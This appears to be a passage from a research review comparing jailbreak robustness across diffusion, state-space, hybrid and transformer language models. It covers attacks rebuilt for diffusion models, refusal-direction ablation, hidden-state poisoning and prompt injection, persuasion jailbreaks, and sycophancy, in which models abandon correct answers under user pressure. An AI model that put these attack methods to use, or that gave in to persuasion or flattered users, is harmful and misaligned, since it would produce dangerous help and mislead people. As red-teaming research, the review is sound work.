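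Yamabe and Sakuma rebuilt GCG around a quantity that is easier to calculate for a diffusion model. The table shows its success on JailbreakBench.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Time per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.0% | 1.0% | – |
| GCG with sampled estimates | 20.0% | 12.5% | over 4 hours |
| GCG rebuilt for diffusion | 58.0% | 49.5% | 12 minutes |

The rebuilt attack succeeded on LLaDA-1.5 about as often as ordinary GCG reportedly did on Llama-3-8B. The weights and architecture hadn't changed, so the earlier low rate mostly reflected an attack poorly suited to the model. The closeness of the match with 50% is a coincidence, since the studies differ, but little of the original gap remains to be explained.

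Results are mixed for attacks that need no such rebuilding. The prompt-rewriting attack PAIR succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA-1.5 in the study by He and colleagues and 45% in the one by Yamabe and Sakuma. Both studies used JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. He and colleagues had the model fill 128 positions in 32 steps, while Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 steps, and the attacker's settings may also have differed. The two results differ by almost as much as the gap that He and colleagues attribute to diffusion. *DiffuGuard* (Li, 2026) reports a success rate of 47.9% for six jailbreak methods on four diffusion models without a defence, and 14.7% with one.

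The success rate of any one attack is only a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve:

$$\text{success of the best attack} \ge \text{success of the attack tested}$$

A high attack success rate proves that a model is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the attack was weak, especially on a new architecture. A low rate still has some practical value, because people who copy existing jailbreaks will often fail, and for a while they may be most of the people who try. But this protection depends on the design being unfamiliar, so it will fade as attackers learn how it works.

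The existing studies can't show that diffusion itself makes a model more robust, because they compare models that differ in much more than how they generate text. Safety varies widely even among diffusion models. MMaDA, which handles both text and images, gave harmful answers to 80% of Yamabe and Sakuma's plain requests, compared with 2% for LLaDA. To isolate the effect of diffusion, researchers could convert a copy of a left-to-right model's pretrained weights to diffusion, as was done to create Dream, then give both versions the same safety training and spend equal effort on fitting attacks to each.

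## Do state-space and hybrid models refuse in the same way as transformers?

State-space models seem to control refusal in much the same way as transformers. The refusal direction, which controls refusal in many transformers, has a close counterpart in a model with no attention. Some inputs can make state-space models lose what they read earlier, which may be a weakness specific to them, but the evidence so far doesn't show that this makes them easier to jailbreak.

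### A memory of fixed size

Like an ordinary transformer, a state-space model writes from left to right. Instead of attention, each layer has a hidden state, a set of numbers that stays the same size however long the text becomes. Mamba, the best-known design, updates this state at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, and $y_t$ is the output it reads from the state. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $B_t$ sets how much of the new token it adds. Both depend on a step size that Mamba computes from the token, so the model can learn to store a name and mostly ignore filler.

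If $A_t$ multiplies one number in the state by 0.99 at each token, 37% of the original value remains after 100 tokens. If the factor is 0.1, only 0.001% remains after five tokens. The model can't access the earlier tokens, so it can't recover information that all its layers have lost. A transformer can access them, but the computation its attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, whereas Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length.

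Hybrids combine recurrent layers, which carry a state forward, with a smaller number of attention layers, which can look back at earlier tokens. Zamba2-7B uses attention in 13 of its 81 layers. Much larger hybrids are now common. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Kimi's recurrent layers use a different update rule from Mamba's, so findings about Mamba may not apply to it.

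### Rotating one model onto another

Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters, has the same refusal direction as two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Copying the direction across doesn't work, because the numbers in two models' activations have no common meaning. They therefore ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and looked for the rotation that best lined up the results:

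$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$$

$X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the activations of the source and target models, with one column per prompt. The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. A more flexible map could make almost any two sets of activations match by stretching some directions and shrinking others. If a rotation or reflection is enough to align the two sets, they must already have had a similar shape.

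A probe trained to recognise harmful prompts in Llama achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on a test set after the rotation into Falcon-Mamba. Fitting the rotation to mismatched prompts reduced the AUROC to 0.33, below chance. In tests that left out one category of harm at a time, discrimination was the hardest category. The rotated probe scored 0.75 on it, and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78.

To test whether the rotated refusal direction also controls refusal, they removed it from the target model's activations and counted how many harmful requests then succeeded. As a control, they removed a random direction that had gone through the same rotation.

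| Target model and place | Source | No change | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the direction from Llama had a slightly larger effect than removing the model's own direction (41.5%), while removing a random direction had no effect.

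The evidence from RWKV-6, a recurrent model with a different design from Mamba, is weaker because the random direction raised the success rate by 29 points, compared with 52 points for the refusal direction. Disturbing this part of RWKV-6 in almost any way seems to weaken its refusals.

In Zamba2, the effect was large at the Mamba layers and small at the attention layers, where the margins of error overlap. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the effects differ because Zamba2 has far more Mamba layers than attention layers, so more of the refusal signal builds up in the Mamba layers, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

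### How much the rotation proves

Bosco and Srinivasan overstate their case when they argue that a rotation has no freedom to create a refusal direction in the target, because some rotation will turn any given direction into any other. They also fitted the rotation to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between these defines the refusal direction. The fit would therefore tend to line up the two refusal directions even if the models had little else in common.

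Before applying the rotation, the researchers also rescaled every dimension of the activations to have the same spread. Without this step, the direction from Mistral had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing the Mistral direction barely changed the success rate.

The safest conclusion is that both kinds of model separate harmful from harmless prompts along a direction that also helps control refusal. It is less certain that their representations match in finer detail. The test with held-out categories gives some support for this closer match, since the rotation worked on kinds of harm that were not used to fit it.

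Evidence for transfer from Falcon-Mamba to a transformer is weaker. When Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction was rotated into Mistral, the judge counted 92.5% of the answers as harmful, but only 3% of them were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore rely on a more flexible map, and removing the direction it produced from Llama raised the success rate from 2.5% to 79.0%. But this map also pulls random directions towards the target's refusal direction, so some of the match may come from the map.

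### Where to read the direction

The right place to estimate the refusal direction depends on the architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan got the best results from a component's output just before the network adds it to the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba that component is the state-space block, in Llama and Mistral it is attention, and in RWKV-6 it is the component that mixes in information from earlier tokens.

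They estimated the direction in one place and used it to strengthen refusal in another. The table shows how often a jailbreak then succeeded. Without the intervention, jailbreaks succeeded about 98% of the time on both models.

| Source of the direction | Place of the intervention | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New output | New output | 6% | 15% |
| New output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
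| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Moving the intervention made little difference, but estimating the direction from the residual stream made the results much worse. Strong interventions with this direction tend to produce repetitive text, which the judge counts as compliance, so the 100% doesn't mean that Falcon-Mamba gave useful help with every harmful request.

This seems to conflict with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who successfully used directions from the residual stream in 13 transformers. The strength of the intervention may explain much of the difference. On Llama, a weak push along a direction taken from the residual stream cut the jailbreak's success from 27.5% to 7.5% without harming the text. A push twice as strong made more than a quarter of the answers incoherent. The residual stream can provide a usable direction in some models, but only within a narrow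 range of strengths. In RWKV-6, a push along the residual stream's direction had no effect, even when it was four times as large as the activations.

Attention has no special role here either. In the two transformers, the direction taken from the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately, worked about as well as or better than the one taken from attention.

Harm can be easy to detect in a part of the model that doesn't control refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe detected harmful prompts from the step size with an AUROC of 0.95, but the model refused just as often when Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant. Other parts of the layer evidently carried enough information for the model to refuse.

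### Does a shared direction make models equally safe?

Bosco and Srinivasan built a defence in which a detector checks each prompt and strengthens the refusal direction if the prompt looks harmful. On Falcon-Mamba, the defence cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 98% to 5% without increasing refusals on their main set of harmless prompts.

The paper acknowledges that a much simpler defence works equally well. If the same detector fires while the model reads the prompt, the software can return a fixed refusal instead of letting the model write an answer. In a direct comparison, both methods stopped every attack. On a harder set of harmless prompts, they had nearly the same over-refusal rate, 46.3% with the refusal direction and 47.5% with the fixed message. The experiment is therefore useful mainly as evidence about how refusal works.

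The shared direction could still save effort when developers have few labelled examples for a new model. With up to 64 labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a direction carried over from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from Falcon-Mamba alone.

Two models can have similar refusal directions and still differ greatly in robustness. Without the defence, the same jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral but only 25% on Llama, so the two transformers differed far more from each other than Mistral did from the state-space model. Codestral-Mamba, a code model with little safety training, rarely refused harmful prompts, even though a probe could identify them perfectly from its activations. Strengthening the supposed refusal direction did not make it refuse. Safety training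 presumably has to connect the recognition of harm to a refusal.

### Inputs that overwrite the state

The fixed-size state creates a possible weakness that has no direct equivalent in attention. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied short inputs that overwrite much of what the state holds. If every token in such an input shrinks the old state by at least a factor $\rho$ below 1, then after $L$ tokens the old contribution is at most

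$$\rho^L \lVert h \rVert$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the size of the state before the input. The new tokens also add their own contribution, which soon outweighs what remains of the old one.

Le Mercier and colleagues found inputs that left the state of Mamba's first layer almost the same whether or not the model had read a passage beforehand. But most of these inputs harmed the model's memory less than others they tried. Each layer has its own state, so overwriting the state of one layer doesn't necessarily make the whole model forget.

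To test the effect on memory, they gave each model the abstract of a research paper, one of seven such inputs, six unrelated abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They converted accuracy into a score:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

Guessing gives a score of 0, and perfect answers give 1.

| Model | Design | No attack | Average over seven inputs | Worst input |
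|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | State-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

The figures for the last two models come from prompts with a reminder to focus on the first abstract.

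Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b are an unusually good pair for comparing architectures because they have the same number of parameters, were trained on the same data and had no later fine-tuning. Mamba's score fell by 62%, while Pythia's rose slightly. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from the architecture.

Pythia could hardly do the task to begin with. Its score of 0.033 corresponds to an accuracy of 51.7%, so falling to random guessing would have lowered it by less than two percentage points. Mamba's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.5%. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the test couldn't have detected a similar loss in Pythia.

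SmolLM3-3B was meant to solve this problem. It answered every question correctly without an attack and almost every question with one. This shows that a transformer can resist these inputs, but SmolLM3 was also trained differently, including fine-tuning to follow instructions. The task may also be so easy for it that a partial loss of information wouldn't show in its answers.

The three models with high scores all had instruction training, and two of them are hybrids with mostly Mamba-type layers. Jamba resisted the seven inputs as well as SmolLM3 did. Its attention layers may have recovered what the other layers lost, as Le Mercier and colleagues suggest, or its training may have taught it to ignore such distractions. Testing a pure state-space model with instruction training would help separate these explanations. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no such model of comparable size, but Falcon-Mamba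 could be compared with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter transformer.

Mamba-2, a newer version of the design, had an accuracy of about 56% without an attack, barely above chance, and the seven inputs had mixed effects on it. A targeted search then found 37 inputs, out of 95 tried, that reduced its accuracy to zero. Because its accuracy was already low, this is a smaller loss than "total collapse" might suggest.

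Le Mercier and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's scores and the size of the activations in one middle layer just after the input. This figure appears to be out of date, because it matches the published activations only if one of the seven inputs scored zero, and the results now list that input's score as 0.275. With the listed scores, the correlation is about −0.1, so it is no longer good evidence that the layer matters, although the layer may still matter.

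### Do hybrids inherit the weakness?

Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy stayed the same or improved on six of the seven inputs but fell by about 10 percentage points on the seventh, so attention doesn't always prevent a loss. One specially optimised input reduced both Jamba's and Pythia's scores to zero, and Le Mercier and colleagues don't treat this as a weakness specific to state-space models.

Their main evidence about Jamba comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make the model do a different task. They compared a plain planted instruction with one preceded by distracting text similar to the overwriting inputs. The distracting text raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74% on Jamba and from 40% to 51% on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 27% to 17% on Llama-3.3-70B.

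These results fit the idea that overwriting helps prompt injection, but they don't establish it. The distracting text could also influence a model through its meaning, as it presumably does in Llama. With a simpler version of the text, the success rate rose by about 46% in relative terms on both Llama-3.3-70B and Jamba. The researchers didn't measure whether Jamba's hidden states had lost the original instructions.

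In *CLASP*, the same team (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) later built a detector for these inputs. It runs each document through a separate Mamba model first and applies a classifier trained on that model's activations. On a collection of résumés, some with malicious text inserted, the detector identified the affected documents with an F1 score of 99.3%. F1 combines the share of malicious documents found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell to 91.6% when the malicious text had a different structure from the training examples. Because the detector runs separately, it could protect a transformer as well as a hybrid.

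### Shared refusals, different disruptions

The two lines of research are compatible. Bosco and Srinivasan studied how a model turns a harmful request into a refusal. Le Mercier and colleagues studied whether a model retains facts from earlier in the text, and they didn't test refusals. A state-space model could represent refusal as a transformer does and still lose information in a way that a transformer wouldn't.

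Overwriting the hidden state probably threatens rules in the system prompt more than behaviour learned in safety training. Safety training is stored in the weights, which no prompt can change, so a model could still refuse a harmful request that comes after the overwriting input. But a pure state-space model has to carry a system prompt rule forward in the hidden state, where that input can erase it. If the model loses a rule against revealing customer records, for example, it may treat a request for them as ordinary. Le Mercier and colleagues warn of this kind of failure but haven't measured it.

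Role-play jailbreaks provide more direct evidence that models with similar refusal directions can fail differently. On Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal while suppressing the role-play persona cut the success rate of one role-play attack from 81.5% to 17.5%. On RWKV-6, the same combination raised the success rate of a role-play attack from 19% to 57%. RWKV-6's harm detector also missed every harmful request in this role-play format, although it had caught all of them in plain form. Bosco and Srinivasan had only one safety-trained version of RWKV-6, so they can't tell whether its architecture or its training is responsible.

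## Do model families differ under persuasion?

Model families differ a great deal in how they respond to persuasion, but so do models within a family. Which models comply most depends on the persuasion technique and the request, and a tactic that makes one company's model more compliant can make another's less compliant. Nearly all the studies compare finished products from different companies, so they provide little evidence about the effect of architecture.

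### Two ways to give in

A persuaded model can fail by helping with a request it should refuse, or by abandoning a correct answer or a position it has taken. Abandoning a correct answer to please the user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts.

A model may resist persuasion to help with a request it should refuse but not persuasion to give up a fact, or the reverse. Whether it should help often depends on who is asking and why, so a plausible reason can change the right response, and a false reason can look like a true one. Who is asking and why has no bearing on a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat. Refusal also comes largely from safety training, while holding on to a fact depends on how well the model knows it and on whether training rewarded agreement.

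### Forty techniques and seven principles

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, ranging from expert endorsement to threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a given technique, then tested rewrites of 50 AdvBench requests on five models. In each trial, they went through the techniques until one worked. After ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% to 94% of requests for Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a three-trial comparison, it never succeeded on either of two Claude models.

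Claude's advantage may be partly an artefact, because the rewriting model had learned from 230 prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5. But persuasive prompts tend to transfer well between models, and PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the target model, succeeded on only 4% of requests for each Claude model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training explains Claude's resistance, though they didn't test this. They also suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, though the two differed by only one request out of 50 after three trials.

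Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, ran a more controlled experiment on one model, GPT-4o mini. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control of similar length and tone that didn't. The prompts asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of principle, request and prompt version, or 28,000 in total. The model complied with an average of 33.3% of requests in the control prompts and 72.0% in the persuasive ones.

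| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Lidocaine, control | Lidocaine, persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment (a small request first) | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
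| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

The seven lidocaine controls all contain the same request without the persuasive cue, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Seemingly neutral wording can therefore affect compliance as much as a principle of persuasion, so this table is a poor basis for ranking the principles.

Meincke and colleagues also tried other insults and drugs, and the average effect over 70,000 conversations was smaller, at 28 points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance only about half the time. In the other cases, the model complied or refused almost regardless of the wording.

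### Three newer models from three companies

In a larger follow-up to their earlier study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They ran 126,000 conversations asking for help making six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

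These rates count partial help as compliance, such as naming ingredients without quantities. The researchers also picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it means 35.3% isn't a typical rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

In their summary, the researchers call the three models "three independent architectures", but they compared three companies' products and didn't examine how the designs differ. Their explanation is that models pick up social patterns from human text and from people's feedback, which would affect all three whatever their architecture.

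The pooled results don't show which of the three is easiest to persuade. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports one case in which an appeal to family ties raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. The average increase from unity was much smaller, from 23% to 45%, but the Haiku result covers only one substance and one pair of prompts.

The effect was less than half as large as in the 2025 study, but this doesn't show that reasoning made the difference, because the new study had no condition with reasoning off and also changed the models, requests and prompts. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers changed the prompts to make some of the persuasion tactics subtler, because newer models often notice a tactic and then comply much less. In a fair comparison, with the same prompts for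 both generations, the newer models would probably look more resistant than the 16-point effect suggests.

### Asking for too much first

The clearest difference in direction comes from what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine models. Each smaller request was for an opinion on which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. Each model received 60 such requests ten times, both directly and after a larger version of the same request.

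| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
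| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes are statistically significant for every model except GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but under persuasion their compliance rates moved in opposite directions on the same questions.

Jordan concludes that the split follows company and model family, not scale. This is only partly right, because Haiku 4.5 behaved more like the other companies' leading models than like Anthropic's other models. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so size could still matter within that company.

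In a control condition that helps explain the pattern, Jordan had each model refuse a large request on an unrelated topic before it received the small one. This raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5. All nine models complied more when the large request was related, which made the small one a concession. They differed in how refusing one request affected their answer to the next.

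The technique's effect also depends on what the user asks for. Six of the models were also tested on requests from public benchmarks that they had sometimes refused. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. None of the six became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Opus 5's large rise in compliance on requests for opinions is therefore poor evidence that it is easy to jailbreak.

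The three models in the 2026 Wharton study are also in Jordan's table, where this technique produced no significant gain for any of them. Jordan tested the same version of GPT-5 mini as that study and cites its finding that commitment raised the share of requests not refused from 32.7% to 65.8%. Even a single model's susceptibility to persuasion therefore depends on the technique.

### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

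Research on beliefs often builds on *The Earth is Flat because...* (2023), which showed that repeated rhetorical appeals could make models endorse false claims. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt its method to test six models. They asked 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether a text was hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four rounds of argument for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again separately, because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer.

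Their main measure is

$$\text{robustness} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{answers right at first but wrong by round four}}{\text{all questions}}\right)$$

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
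| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Huang and colleagues also report the average round at which the answer changed, counting answers that never changed as round six. On general knowledge, the average was 4.8 for GPT-4o mini and 1.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, which usually changed its answer immediately.

GPT-4o mini was comparatively hard to talk out of a fact, but it was easily persuaded to produce an insult in *Call Me A Jerk*, where it complied with 72% of the persuasive requests. The two studies used different prompts, so the contrast is suggestive, but it shows why a single score for "resistance to persuasion" could mislead.

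The robustness measure's denominator includes questions the model got wrong from the start, so a model can score higher because it had fewer correct answers to abandon. A model that answers all of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 40 of those answers scores 60. One that answers only 60 correctly and abandons 30 scores 70, although it abandoned half of its correct answers. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers would avoid this.

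The two Qwen models are the closest to a matched pair. Huang and colleagues argue that comparing them isolates the effect of size because they share an architecture and training data. But later training can differ between sizes, and the researchers ran the two models on different serving systems. The smaller model was more robust, but most of its lead came from the hate speech questions, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. Even this lead depended on the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B's robustness on those questions fell from 61.1 to 4.9 when the researchers asked for a confidence score with each answer.

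### Holding a position when the user only disagrees

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order for the same two sizes of Qwen. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, has 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100 of them, the model defends an assigned position in a debate while the user keeps disagreeing without giving a reason. In the others, the user argues more and more insistently for a stereotype or a false premise that the model should challenge.

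The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the average number of turns before a model first departs from the expected position, up to a maximum of five. A second measure counts how often a model changes sides in a debate. The table shows Turn of Flip for several pairs of closely related models, with the first model's score before the arrow.

| Pair | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
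| Qwen2.5 chat models, 7B → 72B | 0.83 → 4.90 | 0.72 → 1.32 | 1.93 → 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base → chat | – | 1.77 → 1.32 | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base → chat | – | 1.53 → 0.85 | 1.59 → 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → chat | – | 1.17 → 2.36 | 1.51 → 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 4.16 → 4.85 | 1.99 → 2.72 | 2.88 → 3.21 |

Larger models did better within the Qwen family, especially in debates. *PARROT* (2025), a test of 22 models, supports this. When a user asserted a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B adopted it 94% of the time, the 7B model 69% and the 14B model 36%. The conflict with Huang and colleagues may come from differences in the type of pressure. A large model might easily resist a bare assertion but be more responsive to a detailed argument, including a false one. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of pressure on the same questions.

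Hong and colleagues conclude that training a base model to chat makes it more sycophantic. On stereotypes this held for every family except Gemma, which improved considerably. On false premises there was no clear trend. The base models needed example conversations in the prompt to chat at all, and in debates they tended to repeat the same answer from the second turn onwards, so some of their apparent firmness could be repetition. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models changed their answers when challenged whether or not they had been trained on human feedback, so chat training isn't the only source of sycophancy.

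DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, lasted longer than V3 in all three settings, and OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longer than GPT-4o. These are separately trained models, so the benchmark doesn't show how switching thinking on or off would affect a single model.

Comparisons between whole families are even harder to interpret, because the ranking changes with the setting. GPT-4o held its position longer than Gemma-2-9B in debates (4.67 turns versus 3.25) but gave in sooner in conversations involving stereotypes (1.23 turns versus 2.36).

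### Firmness is not always a virtue

A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on SYCON-Bench, because the user in that benchmark never offers a valid reason to change. *FIGS* (2026), a newer sycophancy benchmark, criticises SYCON-Bench for this. A test of beliefs needs some good arguments that the model should accept, just as a jailbreak test needs harmless requests that it should answer.

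A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this by replaying the same conversation with a neutral follow-up and with one that contains the user's opinion. If the answer changes only after the opinion, the opinion is the more likely cause. The study covered eleven models, with 24,000 follow-ups per model on moral questions alone.

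Several turns of pressure don't always affect a model more than one turn. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images and measured how often they gave in to the user in their written reasoning. Overall, the odds of Grok 4.2 Reasoning giving in were about 41 times as high under one-turn pressure as under several turns. On a set of medical images, several turns had more effect across the models as a whole. One-turn results may therefore not predict results in longer conversations, as in Cisco's jailbreak tests.

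Some recent results also suggest that models don't simply defer to people. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and found that none stuck to a view more often when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to the model itself. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional engagement. Persuasion tactics borrowed from psychology may therefore work on models for different reasons than on people.

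### Does a persuadable model also fall to technical attacks?

Zeng and colleagues compared persuasion with several technical attacks on the same five models. The table shows the success rates for persuasion, PAIR and GCG.

| Model | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

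The models rank in the same order under persuasion and PAIR. Both attacks use ordinary language, so they may exploit similar weaknesses. Under GCG, GPT-4 is among the safest models, although persuasion succeeded on it more often than on any other model. Zeng and colleagues optimised the GCG strings on open models and then used them on GPT-4, so GCG may have had no success there only because the strings transferred badly.

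In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran a much larger test on three recent Anthropic models. The test compared a single persuasive rewrite with a tree search, in which an attacker model tries several prompts, develops the promising ones and drops the rest. Franco tried each attack on 7,826 harmful requests per model and counted a success only when four out of five judges agreed.

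| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Tree search, answered requests only | Persuasion, answered requests only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 10.13% | 3.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 9.74% | 0.69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 12.07% | 9.50% |

The models rank in the same order under both attacks, but the gaps between them are very different. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are nearly tied under tree search, while persuasion succeeded two and a half times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8. The success rate of persuasion rose 18-fold from Fable 5 to its successor.

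Franco concludes that these models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion, because their rates under tree search are similar once empty responses are excluded. However, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of all attempts and Opus 4.8 to only 9%, so the last two columns cover different requests for each model. If Fable 5 withheld answers to the most dangerous requests, excluding them leaves part of its protection out of the comparison. The persuasion gap remains whether or not empty responses are excluded.

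The size of that gap is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. The attacker gets no feedback from the target on a persuasive rewrite, so success depends heavily on how well it writes the first time. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the 18-fold increase is due to the target.

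## How much do training and chance matter when the architecture is fixed?

Training matters a great deal. In one experiment, extra safety training cut Mistral-7B's average jailbreak score from 51 to 5 out of 100 without changing its architecture. Gains like this often shrink when attackers adapt, however. Chance has less effect than training on how often jailbreaks succeed, at least in small models, but it also changes which ones succeed.

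### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

Safety training often teaches a model little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when it was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Since models tend to continue as they started, a model can do well on normal safety tests even if training has changed only the first few words of its answers.

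The chat model seems to have learned this shortcut. Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to the base and chat models and compared their predictions at each token. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

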